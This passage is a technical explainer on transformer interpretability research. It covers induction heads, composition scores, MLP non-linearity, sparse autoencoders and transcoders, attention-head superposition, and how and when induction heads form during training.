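One of these terms is enough to produce an induction head. Suppose a first-layer head $p$ always attends to the previous token. At position $j$ it writes $W^p_{OV} W_E\, t_{j-1}$, a vector that depends on the token before $j$. If a second-layer head $h$ uses this vector to compute its key, its score for attending from position $i$ to position $j$ contains the term

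$$t_i^\top\,\big(W_E^\top\, W^h_{QK}\, W^p_{OV}\, W_E\big)\, t_{j-1}$$

The matrix in brackets is another token-by-token table, with an entry for each pairing of the current token and the token before position $j$. If its largest entries are on the diagonal, the score is high when those two tokens are the same, so the head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence.

In the sequence A B C A, suppose the last A's attention score is 5 for any position that comes right after an A and 0 for every other position. Since $e^5 \approx 148.4$ and $e^0 = 1$, the last A divides its attention as follows.

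| Position | Token | Preceding token | Score | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | B | A | 5 | 0.980 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

The share of attention on B is $148.4 / (148.4 + 3) \approx 0.98$. The OV circuit then copies B. If full attention to a token would add 4 to its logit, B's logit rises by about 3.9, while those of A and C barely change. This multiplies B's probability relative to a token not in the sequence by about 50.

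A longer text needs a larger difference in scores. With 500 positions and a single match, a score of 5 would put only 23% of the attention on the right token, and reaching 98% would take a score of about 10. The start token, which an induction head attends to when nothing matches, needs a score between those of a non-matching token and a match. With a score of 3 in the short example, the start token would get 83% of the attention when the current token was new but only 12% when the current token was the repeated A.

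One-layer models cannot form this circuit because their attention scores contain no K-composition term. *Attention with Markov* reports that when transformers were trained on sequences where each symbol depends only on the one before, models with two or more layers consistently formed induction heads, and single-layer models could not.

This is the minimal version of the circuit. In other two-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found first-layer heads that attend slightly further back than the previous token, presumably so that an induction head can match more of the preceding text.

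### Checking the explanation

The derivation predicts that an induction head has an OV circuit that copies and a K-composition term that matches identical tokens, so both tables should have mostly positive eigenvalues. Elhage and colleagues scored the heads of their two-layer model on how positive each table's eigenvalues were, and all the induction heads scored extremely high on both.

They considered whether this check was circular, because they had first noticed these heads for their large amount of K-composition. Their selection did not require positive eigenvalues in either circuit, because they had measured only the amount of K-composition and not its sign. Reversing the sign of every query weight would leave the amount unchanged but make the head attend away from matches instead of toward them.

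The researchers also tested the heads by showing the model a random sequence of tokens three times in a row. They multiplied each share of attention by the size of the value vector at that position. This weighting matters because an idle head puts a lot of attention on the start token but copies almost nothing from it. As predicted, the heads attended to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token. This was good evidence that the heads use repetition itself, but it did not show how they find the right position, which the eigenvalues help to establish. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* later tested the mechanism on another two-layer attention-only model, with eight heads per layer.

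Elhage and colleagues also had to justify ignoring V-composition. No single virtual head looked important, but 144 small effects might add up. They measured the combined effect by running the model several times:

1. Run the model normally and record all its attention patterns.
2. Run it with those patterns fixed and save each head's output, but add zeros to the residual stream instead. Only the direct path then reaches the logits.
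3. Run it again with the same patterns, adding the outputs saved in the previous step. The logits then include the direct path and the individual heads, but no virtual heads.

Comparing the loss in the last step with the normal loss gives the combined contribution of the virtual heads, which was small. Among the individual heads, those in the second layer mattered more than those in the first. The recorded patterns already contained the effects of Q- and K-composition, so this experiment does not measure either. The researchers expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models, which have many more possible combinations of heads.

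Which kind of composition matters also depends on the task. K-composition dominated in Elhage and colleagues' model, but it does not dominate in every two-layer attention-only transformer. Adhikari trained one with a single head per layer on the repeated-name task, then removed the first layer's output from the second-layer head's queries, keys or values. Accuracy fell by about 100% without Q-composition, 93% without V-composition and 27% without K-composition.

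### The corrected composition diagram

To find out which heads worked together, Elhage and colleagues had calculated a composition score for every pair. For K-composition, it is

$$\frac{\lVert W^{h_2}_{QK}\, W^{h_1}_{OV}\rVert_F}{\lVert W^{h_2}_{QK}\rVert_F\;\lVert W^{h_1}_{OV}\rVert_F}$$

The Frobenius norm, $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high when the later head reads strongly from the part of the residual stream where the earlier head writes. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) uses the same measure to track pairs of heads during training. In the 2021 diagram, the only significant composition was K-composition between one first-layer head and some second-layer heads, and most heads appeared to operate independently.

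After publication, the researchers found a bug in their software. To save computation, it reordered the matrices inside the norm. This is safe for eigenvalues but not for norms, since $AB$ can have a norm of 1 when $BA$ is zero. The faulty score measured how much a head built its queries from the same part of the residual stream that the earlier head had written to. An induction head does this with a previous-token head, so the score detected induction circuits but missed most other kinds of composition.

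The corrected diagram still shows strong K-composition with the previous-token head, but it also shows that two of the induction heads rely on another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens. The basic mechanism therefore still holds, but the claim that it was almost the only interaction between heads is wrong. The bug affected only this diagram. The eigenvalue argument also still holds, because the faulty score also ignored the sign.

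### What it means to understand these models

Elhage and colleagues claim to understand their one-layer models the way one understands a very large linear regression or database. There is no algorithm left to discover, and every table entry has a meaning in terms of tokens. But the model is too large for anyone to hold in mind as a whole. One head's OV table has about 2.5 billion entries. With 12 heads, the QK and OV tables and the direct path have more than 60 billion entries in total, several hundred times the number of weights they were computed from.

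Individual entries can also be misleading. A head may have a zero for some skip-trigram because another head handles it. QK scores are comparable only within the row for one current token, since adding the same amount to every score in a row leaves the attention unchanged. Tokens also compete for attention, a complication that the comparison with linear regression leaves out.

For larger models, the individual head may also be the wrong unit to study. In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues reported early results from an 18-layer transformer. They trained a substitute for an attention layer, made of 100,000 features that each move one kind of information and can draw on several heads. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features to be equally accurate. This suggests that many attention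 behaviours are spread across heads, so the tables of any one head would show only part of them.

The same experiments gave some evidence that where information moves and what information moves are linked, and are better studied together. Jermyn and colleagues think the main unsolved problem is why models attend where they do. For example, a model answering a multiple-choice question has to attend to one of the options, which is harder than copying that option afterwards. In a one-layer model, the QK table contains the scores behind this choice, but in a deep model the queries and keys depend on the outputs of all earlier layers.

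## What MLP layers add, and the tools for reading them

Path expansion works because matrix multiplication distributes over addition. If the residual stream is the sum of a token's embedding and the outputs of twelve heads, multiplying the sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each of the thirteen parts and adding the results. An MLP layer can't be split up this way because it includes a non-linear function. It multiplies the residual stream by an input matrix to get one number per neuron, applies the non-linear function to each number, and multiplies the results by an output matrix.

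The simplest non-linear function in common use, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose one head adds 1 to a neuron's input and another head subtracts 1. Then

$$\text{ReLU}(1) + \text{ReLU}(-1) = 1, \qquad \text{but} \qquad \text{ReLU}(1 - 1) = 0$$

The neuron's output is therefore not a sum of separate contributions from each head, and each head's importance depends on the other. Removing the head that adds 1 changes nothing while the other head is in place, but lowers the neuron's output from 1 to 0 if the other head is already gone. GELU is smoother but causes the same problem.

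### Which parts remain readable

In a one-layer model, the non-linear step is the only obstacle. Elhage and colleagues show that the inputs to the neurons expand into paths just as the logits of an attention-only model do. With $W_I$ for the MLP layer's input matrix, the inputs at position $i$ are

$$W_I W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\,\big(W_I W^h_{OV} W_E\big)\, t_j$$

For each neuron, we can therefore list how strongly every token raises or lowers its pre-activation, both directly and through each head. The output matrix followed by the unembedding gives the neuron's effect on every logit. Anyone who can interpret the neuron's inputs can then read off its whole role in the model.

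With ReLU, researchers could also fix which neurons are on for a given text, as they fix attention patterns, and the model would then be linear for that text. But a layer of 3,072 neurons has about 1.5 million on-off settings over 500 tokens, one for each neuron at each token. Nothing explains these settings the way the QK table explains a one-layer model's attention patterns.

Deeper models are harder to interpret because later heads take the outputs of earlier MLP layers as input. An induction head in the second layer computes its keys from the embedding, the first-layer heads and the first MLP layer. A token-to-token table built only from the embedding and the heads omits the MLP layer's contribution, so it can miss part of what determines where the head attends. Such interactions keep the readable share of a standard model's parameters below one third.

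### What a neuron can compute

The non-linear step also lets a model do things that a head does badly. A neuron after the attention layer can prevent errors like "keep in bay". Suppose it receives 1 when a head has copied "keep" to the current position, 1 when the current token is "in", and a constant −1. Its output is ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 when both words are present and 0 if either is missing. The neuron can therefore raise the logit for "mind" only after "keep" and "in", and another neuron can do the same for "bay" after "keep" and "at".

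Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found signs of this division of labour in a one-layer model with an MLP layer. They suggest that attention heads are suited to relations among three tokens, while MLP layers can combine evidence from many, for instance to detect that a passage is in base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits. The roles overlap, since the model also used its MLP layer to predict the "19" in "COVID-19", which attention alone could do.

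### Counting the first MLP layer as part of the embedding

In work on GPT-2 Small, researchers have often dealt with the first MLP layer by treating it as an extension of the token embedding. At each position, this layer reads the token's embedding plus whatever the first attention layer added. If one ignores the attention layer's part, and the position information that GPT-2 adds to the embedding, the MLP layer's output depends only on the current token. One can then run the layer once for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary and store the results:

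$$E'(t) = W_E\, t + \text{MLP}_1(W_E\, t)$$

Replacing $W_E$ with $E'$ in the QK and OV tables of later heads lets the analysis include the first MLP layer without explaining its neurons. This doesn't work for later MLP layers, because their inputs vary too much with the surrounding text.

The shortcut also fails when the first MLP layer relies on information from other positions. Indirect evidence suggests that early neurons often use such information. In models of 16 to 64 layers, *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) found early neurons that respond to the "ing" in "Trending", a word the tokenizer splits in two, and others that respond to "die" only in German, Dutch or Afrikaans text. A table with one entry per token can't represent either kind of neuron.

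### Changing the non-linear function

To read later MLP layers, researchers have to work out what the neurons represent, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in Bricken and colleagues' model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features (meaningful properties of the text) than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. The combinations overlap, but this causes little interference if only a few features are active at a time.

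The 2022 paper tried to reduce the problem by replacing GELU with a new function, the softmax linear unit or SoLU:

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \times \text{softmax}(x)$$

SoLU favours features that use a single neuron. It leaves the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to a quarter of its size. Models that used SoLU alone performed like ordinary ones 30 to 50% smaller. Adding an extra layer normalisation after SoLU removed this loss in performance.

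Evaluators then looked at 60 neurons from each SoLU model and 60 from the matching ordinary model, without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, reading passages where it was most active, and counted it as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models of 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the interpretable share from about 35% to about 60%. At 64 layers the figures were 33% and 42%, a difference of five neurons, which could easily be due to chance.

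The SoLU models may have been harder to understand than these figures suggest, for two reasons. First, the layer normalisation that restored performance also enlarges small activations, so features spread over many neurons can still pass through. In one informal check, a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right" had many more unrelated weak activations after the normalisation than before it. Second, the researchers lost confidence in their measure. They later added a note that a neuron with consistent strong activations may still be polysemantic at lower activation levels, which the evaluators didn't examine.

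SoLU was still useful for exploration, especially in the one-layer model, where researchers could check a neuron's apparent meaning against its effect on the logits. One neuron activated on base64 text, raising the logits of mixed-case fragments and lowering those of common English words.

### Dictionary learning on a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues left the model alone and looked for its features after training. They called a one-layer transformer with an ordinary MLP layer perhaps the simplest language model that nobody understood, and chose one with 512 neurons. Their tool was a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild the neurons' activations from a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. It approximates the vector of activations $x$ as

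$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ among the neurons, $f_i(x)$ is how active the feature is, and $b$ is a constant. Training penalises both errors in the reconstruction and the total activity of the features. The main autoencoder had 4,096 features, eight for every neuron.

A blinded evaluator scored a sample of features and neurons over their whole range of activation, which avoided the weakness of the SoLU test. Scores above 8 meant quite interpretable. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, so the evaluator could not even form a guess about a typical neuron. The sample was small (162 features and neurons), and the evaluator was one of the researchers. In an automated test, a language model read a description of each feature or neuron and had to pick out the tokens whose logits that feature or neuron raised. It was right 74% of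 the time for features and 58% for neurons, against 50% by chance. This is useful evidence because the autoencoder had no access to the logits in training.

The researchers also ran the method on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, and the others made little sense. The more complex features in the trained model therefore can't come from the training text alone.

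When the researchers replaced the MLP layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the reduction in loss that the layer provides. A run with 131,072 features kept 94.5%. These figures measure how well the features can replace the activations, and a feature can improve them even if no one understands it. Each further gain probably requires more features than the last.

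It is also unclear how many features there are to find. An autoencoder with 512 features had one for base64 text, one with 4,096 had three, and larger ones had more. Bricken and colleagues see the smaller sets as summaries of the larger ones, so the "right" number may matter less than it appears. Still, the list of features depends partly on the autoencoder size the researcher chose.

Anthropic later applied the method to an eight-layer model. *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports that features in the last layer resembled those of the one-layer model, often responding to single tokens and predicting likely continuations. More abstract features, such as one for descriptions of conflicts between people, appeared in the middle layers. The researchers looked mainly for features relevant to safety, so the sample was not random, but the results suggest that a one-layer model is a better guide to the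 end of a deep model than to its middle.

### Training models to be sparse

Bricken and colleagues tried a seemingly simpler approach, which was to train models with few active neurons from the start so that each neuron could have one meaning. They gave it up, even after training models in which only one neuron was active at a time. They explain why with a toy case in which four equally common features each determine a different next token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off.

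| The neuron is on for | What the model knows when it is on | What it knows when it is off | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A only | The right token | One of three tokens | ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82 |
| Features A and B | One of two tokens | One of two tokens | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |

The neuron with two meanings gives the lower loss, so training favours it. Training favours such neurons whenever a model has fewer neurons than useful distinctions to represent.

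Sparse models also reused neurons in other ways. Anthropic describes a one-layer model with a neuron that responded to "it's", "and/" and phrases like "many of". No other neuron distinguished these cases, but the model could still tell them apart by the current token, which remained in the residual stream. The researchers then changed the model so that only the MLP layer's output reached the logits. In the new model, one neuron was weakly active for personal pronouns and strongly active for the "m" in "diplomacy", and the model used the strength of the activation to choose between suitable continuations. Both arrangements are harder to detect than ordinary superposition.

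These experiments limited how many neurons are active. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, from 2025, instead have most of their weights set to zero. This leaves researchers fewer connections to trace, whatever each neuron responds to.

### From features to circuits

A sparse autoencoder describes an MLP layer's activations but does not explain how the layer produced them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that each feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own non-linear function. Tracing a feature back through all of them gives a circuit too large to understand.

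A transcoder avoids this by replacing the MLP layer. It predicts the layer's output from its input, using a large set of features of which only a few are active at a time. Each feature has input weights that read directly from the residual stream and output weights that write directly to it. Multiplying a feature's input weights by a head's OV matrix and the embedding gives a list of tokens that activate the feature through that head, just as with a neuron in a one-layer model. Path expansion then works on either side of each feature, with one non-linear step in between. However, a transcoder is trained to match the layer's output, and it could compute that output differently from the original layer.

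In 2024, researchers also trained sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs of a two-layer GELU model and found features for induction, among others. These features are easier to trace back than MLP features because an attention layer is linear once its pattern is fixed. Jermyn and colleagues found similar features in larger models, but considered them only moderately useful for working out circuits, since one could often guess the attention features from the MLP features. Attention-output features also don't explain why a head attends where it does.

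Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address that gap. If the residual stream at each of two positions is roughly a sum of features, the attention score between them splits into a sum over pairs:

$$\text{score}_{ij} \approx \sum_{a,b} f_a(x_i)\, f_b(x_j)\; d_a^\top W_{QK}\, d_b$$

This is a QK table with features in place of tokens. The features can include any output of earlier MLP layers, so the method works where token tables are inadequate.

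*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) applied it to Claude Haiku 3.5, Anthropic's commercial model. In a poem, one head attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" had not occurred before, so a token-to-token table would have shown no match. The strongest pair of features linked an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copied the line break, as an ordinary induction head would.

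Another head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". The "a" mattered only because an earlier head had written features about Zambia there, and the later head tends to link places that don't belong together. When the researchers changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

A sum over features explains only the part of each vector that the features reconstruct. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) therefore reports how much of an attention score its components leave unexplained. Without such a figure, readers can't tell whether a plausible pair of features accounts for most of a score or only a small part of it.

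### Superposition across attention heads

Even without MLP layers, each part of a model may not have one clear job. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* describes one-layer attention-only models trained on random tokens, with certain skip-trigrams made more frequent than chance. These skip-trigrams shared an earlier token but had different endings depending on the current token. A single head makes errors with such patterns, such as "keep in bay". When there were more of these skip-trigrams than heads, the models spread each one over at least two heads. The researchers called this attention-head superposition and warned that studying one head alone could be misleading.

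Two months later they had a different explanation. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) analyses a simpler model with two heads, which can learn a large number of these skip-trigrams without error. Suppose that token 4 should follow token 1, and token 5 should follow token 2, but only if token 0 appeared earlier. One head always attends to the current token and raises the ending that goes with it. The other attends to token 0 if it is present and writes nothing. If token 0 is absent, this head attends to the current token and cancels the first head's output. With 5 as an invented size for the effect:

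| Text | Always-on head | Cancelling head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 … 1 | +5 to token 4 | 0 | +5 to token 4 |
| 1, with no earlier 0 | +5 to token 4 | −5 to token 4 | 0 |
| 0 … 2 | +5 to token 5 | 0 | +5 to token 5 |
| 2, with no earlier 0 | +5 to token 5 | −5 to token 5 | 0 |

This algorithm is exact and uses the competition for attention that Shlegeris described. The trained models were less tidy, with each head taking the always-on role for some skip-trigrams and the cancelling role for others. The researchers were no longer sure that "superposition" was the right word. A commenter on *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* goes further and blames the confusion on treating a one-layer attention model as a set of skip-trigrams. The commenter argues that spreading a computation over several heads does not show that the model is fitting in more circuits than it has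 room for.

Under either explanation, someone who looked only at the cancelling head would see it lower the scores of the correct endings and might wrongly conclude that it was harmful or broken.

A later toy model is a better example of strict superposition. Anthropic generated data with five artificial heads and trained a model with only two heads to reproduce their combined output. The model arranged the five in a regular geometric pattern, like those that appear when features share neurons. This happened when the OV circuits were sparse but generally not when they were dense. The result shows that superposition can occur across heads, though the researchers built the five separate units into the data.

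The main evidence from real language models comes from the 18-layer transformer of Jermyn and colleagues. Besides the experiments that tied each feature to one head, they trained sparse autoencoders on two layers that contained clear induction heads. A single autoencoder covering both layers matched the accuracy of two separate ones with about half as many active features. This suggests that some attention features are spread across several layers as well as several heads.

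A single head can also do several unrelated jobs. Luger and colleagues found one in Claude Haiku 3.5 that links the two parts of a year, such as "1" and "776", joins the parts of long words, and attends from one line break to an earlier one. Earlier work had studied only its attention between line breaks, which helps track line width. Even the rule for years was less simple than it looked, since the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

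### How heads and neurons work together

The tools above mostly treat one type of layer at a time. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied how attention heads pass information to neurons in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*. They started from neurons near the end of GPT-2 Large whose output weights closely match one token, so activating the neuron makes that token more likely. For each neuron, they found the passages that activated it most and measured how much each earlier head contributed to its input. This contribution is the product of the head's output and the neuron's input weights, which is calculated before the neuron's non-linear step.

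Some heads activated a neuron only in certain contexts. One head contributed to the "as" neuron in phrases like "as early as" but not in "such as". Another contributed to the "number" neuron in phrases about rankings, such as "number one", while a different head did so in phrases like "passport number". The heads detect the context, and the neuron maps several contexts to the same prediction. In an attention-only model, each head would have to write that prediction to the logits separately.

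It is uncertain how common this arrangement is. The researchers had GPT-4 describe when each head was active and then use the description to predict the head's activity on new passages. The average score was 0.575, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Scores also beat a random baseline in smaller GPT-2 models and in two Pythia models. The clear examples are therefore real patterns in the data, but most heads did not have a short description that predicted their behaviour well.

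The division between attention heads moving information and MLP layers processing it is also not strict. Jermyn and colleagues found attention features that attended only to the current token, which suggests that some heads do the local processing expected of an MLP layer, and there is a proof that heads can imitate such a layer. Some MLP neurons seem to free up space in the residual stream, which all layers share. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier MLP layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. They found neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, and suggest that these erase information that earlier layers wrote. If so, a head's output may reach some later layers but not others, and researchers could not tell this from the head's weights alone.

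## Watching induction heads form during training

Olsson and colleagues followed all 34 of their models through training. In every model with two or more layers, the in-context learning score started below 0.15 nats, rose sharply to about 0.4 nats early in training, and then hardly changed. Induction heads appeared during this rise. The ordinary one-layer models never formed induction heads, and their scores stayed low.

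More than three quarters of the final score formed in this window. The limits of 0.15 and 0.4 guarantee only about 62%, so the typical score beforehand must have been below 0.1.

### Other changes in the same window

The score compares only two positions in the text, so the researchers also plotted how quickly the loss fell from one position to later ones. Before the window, predictions mostly stopped improving after about the 50th token, but after the window they kept improving well past it. The jump therefore doesn't depend on the choice of the 50th and 500th tokens.

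The training loss also has a small bump in this window, where it briefly falls faster. Everywhere else in training, the improvement steadily slows. The loss is an average over many thousands of tokens, and an ability like arithmetic would barely affect it, so a visible bump means predictions changed on a large share of the text. In the small models, the loss also first separates from that of a one-layer model during this window.

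To compare the models' predictions, the researchers took one token from each of 10,000 passages and recorded the losses on those tokens at every snapshot, which gave a list of 10,000 numbers per snapshot. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which such lists vary most, to plot each model's training as a path in two dimensions. The paths of all the deeper models turn sharply during the window, while those of the one-layer models don't. In the Harry Potter paragraph, most of the changes over this period were on repeated tokens, though this is only one example.

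The weights changed too. For each head after the first layer, the researchers calculated the K-composition term that links it to earlier previous-token heads and summed the term's eigenvalues. A large positive sum means the head tends to match identical tokens. In the small attention-only models, this sum agreed well with the prefix-matching score, which is measured from behaviour alone.

The small models with MLP layers gave essentially the same results. The six-layer model also had a sudden spike in its loss, which nobody could explain. Ranking the model sizes by how fast their loss was falling gives opposite orders before and after the phase change, but the paper contradicts itself about which sizes were faster before it.

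### When the change happens

The paper gives two ranges for when the phase change occurs. In the main text, it occurs at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or 1–2% of the way through training for large models. In the section on model details, it occurs at about 1 to 3 billion tokens for the small models. Some copies of the web version print the second range as "13 billion", apparently because a hyphen was lost. The small models trained on only about 10 billion tokens, so that figure can't be right.

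The difference between the two windows matters for ruling out other causes. The researchers reduced weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero, at about 5 billion tokens. They describe this as well after the phase change, which is true of the earlier window, but the later window ends at that point. They also raised the learning rate gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the earlier window. Neither setting can explain the phase change alone, because the one-layer models had the same schedule and didn't go through it, but the schedule could still have affected the timing.

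### Where induction heads sit

In the attention-only models, induction heads form in the last layer. In the five- and six-layer models with MLP layers, more of them form in the second-to-last layer. In the 24- and 40-layer full-scale models, most are in the first half of the network. The position also varies among large models from different developers. Tom Lieberum's candidate induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo mostly start around the middle of the network.

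The comparison at five and six layers is the most informative about MLP layers, because the versions with and without them have the same depth and were trained on the same text. But each model was trained only once, and the models with MLP layers are also larger.

Olsson and colleagues don't explain the pattern, but it may arise because later layers use an induction head's output. Olsson and colleagues suggest this for a head in the 40-layer model that helps with translation, because it attends to the right word but doesn't always raise the logit of the correct translation. A head in the last layer can affect the prediction only directly, since no later layer processes its output. If this explanation is right, attention-only models are a better guide to how induction heads find their targets than to what larger models do with the result.

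### What else could explain the coincidence

Induction heads and the higher score are very unlikely to have appeared together in so many models by chance, but something else could have caused both.

The shared order of the training text is one possible explanation, but the models trained only on books already make it unlikely. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) gives more direct evidence. The researchers estimated how much individual training samples contributed to induction heads and found the influential samples spread evenly over training. They then replaced influential samples from steps 1,400 to 1,500, when the heads were emerging, with influential samples from earlier or later. Replacements from either period worked better than random samples. Induction heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the samples in that window. The abrupt change therefore doesn't seem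 to require special text at the moment it happens.

The full-scale models have too few snapshots to show whether the changes were really simultaneous, but the small models don't have this problem.

The most serious alternative is that the model learns something more general during the phase change. Olsson and colleagues suggest that it may learn to combine heads from different layers. Induction heads would then be just one result, and other combinations could account for part of the higher score. This is more plausible in large models, which can form many combinations that small models can't. One-layer models can't form any of these combinations, so their failure to improve is consistent with both explanations.

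*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that removing an induction head from a trained model can provide causal evidence that the model needs the head at that stage. It doesn't show that the formation of the circuit caused the ability to develop.

### Why the score stays near 0.4 nats

After the phase change, model size and further training have little effect on the score, although one would normally expect both to raise it. To check whether this result depended on their choice of token positions, the researchers compared the loss at the last token of the 8,192-token context with the loss at various earlier tokens. Model size still made little difference, and for some choices of earlier token the small models gained slightly more than the large ones.

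The same drop in loss may be harder for a large model to achieve, because it has already made the easier improvements by the 50th token. Suppose a small model's loss falls from 3.4 to 3.0 nats between the two positions, while a large model's falls from 2.4 to 2.0. Both score 0.4, but the large model's loss has fallen by 17% and the small model's by only 12%.

This makes the result less surprising, but it doesn't explain why the two effects cancel so closely. Olsson and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the information a model gains from context may overlap little with what it can learn in other ways. For example, a model can't learn the name of a character in a new story from training. Small and large models both have to get it from the text, and both may gain about as much from doing so. Nobody has tested whether cases like this make up enough of the score to keep it constant.

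The score can also stay constant while the mechanism behind it changes. The loss at the 50th token keeps falling, so a model may need new mechanisms to maintain the same gap. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found that induction heads appear in Pythia models at around step 1,000, but function-vector heads appear only at around step 16,000. The output of a function-vector head encodes the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared and kept rising throughout training. The case that induction heads account for most of the score is therefore stronger at the phase change than at the end of training.

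### Stages in the 3-million-parameter model

Later studies divided the training of the two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer into five stages. Hoogland and colleagues introduced them in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, and *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* describes them as follows:

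| Stage | What the model learns |
|---|---|
| LM1 | Bigrams |
| LM2 | Longer phrases and skip-trigram-like patterns |
| LM3 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | Induction heads |
| LM5 | No major new structure, as training converges |

Of 50,000 training steps, stage LM1 ends at step 900, LM3 at step 9,000 and LM4 at step 17,500. The order fits the mechanism that Elhage and colleagues derived from the weights, since an induction head can't attend to the right token until a previous-token head has copied the information it uses. The order also shows that the model can learn a good deal about nearby words before it has induction heads.

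Hoogland and colleagues also trained a transformer on linear regression, where it has to infer a numerical rule from examples in its input. It learned the best prediction it could make without context in the first 1,000 steps, then acquired in-context learning between steps 1,000 and 40,000. Copying an earlier answer helps little in this task, so a model can start to benefit from context partway through training for reasons other than copying.

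In the language model, the previous-token heads are the second and fifth heads of the first layer, and the induction heads are the last two of the second layer. The sixth head of the first layer attends to the current token. Wang and colleagues used these known heads to test a different way of tracking how heads develop. They made small random changes to the weights of one head at a time, favouring changes that did little damage to the model overall, and measured whether the loss on a particular token rose and fell with the average loss. The head was probably helping to predict that token if the two losses moved together more strongly than they did for a typical token, and probably making the prediction worse if they moved in opposite directions.

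Doing this for all 16 heads gives 16 numbers, called susceptibilities, for each token in its context. The researchers placed tokens with similar susceptibilities close together on a two-dimensional map and drew the map at four points in training, the ends of LM1, LM3, LM4 and LM5. At step 900, different types of token were still largely mixed. Repeated pairs of tokens later separated from the rest as the induction circuit formed. To make sure these pairs tested induction, the researchers counted only those in which the second token follows the first at most 5% of the time in general.

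The separation accounts for a small part of the total variation. A single direction accounted for 98.8% of the variation in susceptibilities at step 900 and still 95.2% at the end of training. This direction mostly reflects whether the heads as a whole support or oppose a token. The mapping method can also distort distances between groups, so Wang and colleagues relied only on large-scale patterns they could confirm in the original numbers.

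In the three other training runs of this model, the same types of token tended to appear in the same parts of the map, and the maps developed in similar ways. This makes it less likely that the general course of development depends on one particular starting point or order of text, but four runs of the same small model don't show whether other designs develop the same way.

The five stages describe a model without MLP layers. One sentence in Wang and colleagues' paper lists MLP weights among the model's parts, but the architecture it describes has none. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) provides the closest record from a small model with MLP layers. The researchers trained a 14-million-parameter Pythia model from scratch and saved it every 100 steps for the first 20,000. They measured how closely the losses on different tokens moved together under small changes to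 the weights. For tokens in repeated sequences, this link strengthened just after the induction scores of a few heads began to rise. The other heads showed no such rise. This supports the connection between induction heads and repeated text in a model with MLP layers, but it doesn't test whether the five stages occur there.

### Predicting when induction heads form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, asked whether one could predict the timing before training starts. They trained GPT-2 models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of English web text, varying the number of passages in each update and the length of the passages. To find when induction heads began to form, they fitted three straight lines to the curve of the best prefix-matching score and took the point where the first line,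 which is nearly flat, meets the second. With six Pythia models included, they had 35 models and arrived at

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}$$

where $U$ is the number of updates before induction heads begin to form, $B$ is the number of passages per update, and $C$ is the number of tokens per passage. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates by about 23%. But each update then contains twice as many tokens, so the model needs about 55% more text in total.

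The equation gives these predictions for four set-ups:

| Set-up | Passages per update | Tokens per passage | Updates | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, small batch | 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| GPT-2, larger batch | 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 170 million |
| Pythia | 1,024 | 2,048 | 390 | 820 million |
| Olsson and colleagues' small models | about 122 | 8,192 | 360 | 360 million |

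Adding model size to the equation didn't improve it. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, and when the researchers fitted the equation to four fifths of the models, it usually explained 80 to 90% of the variation in the rest. The evidence is thinner above 350 million parameters, where it comes only from Pythia models that all used the same batch size and passage length.

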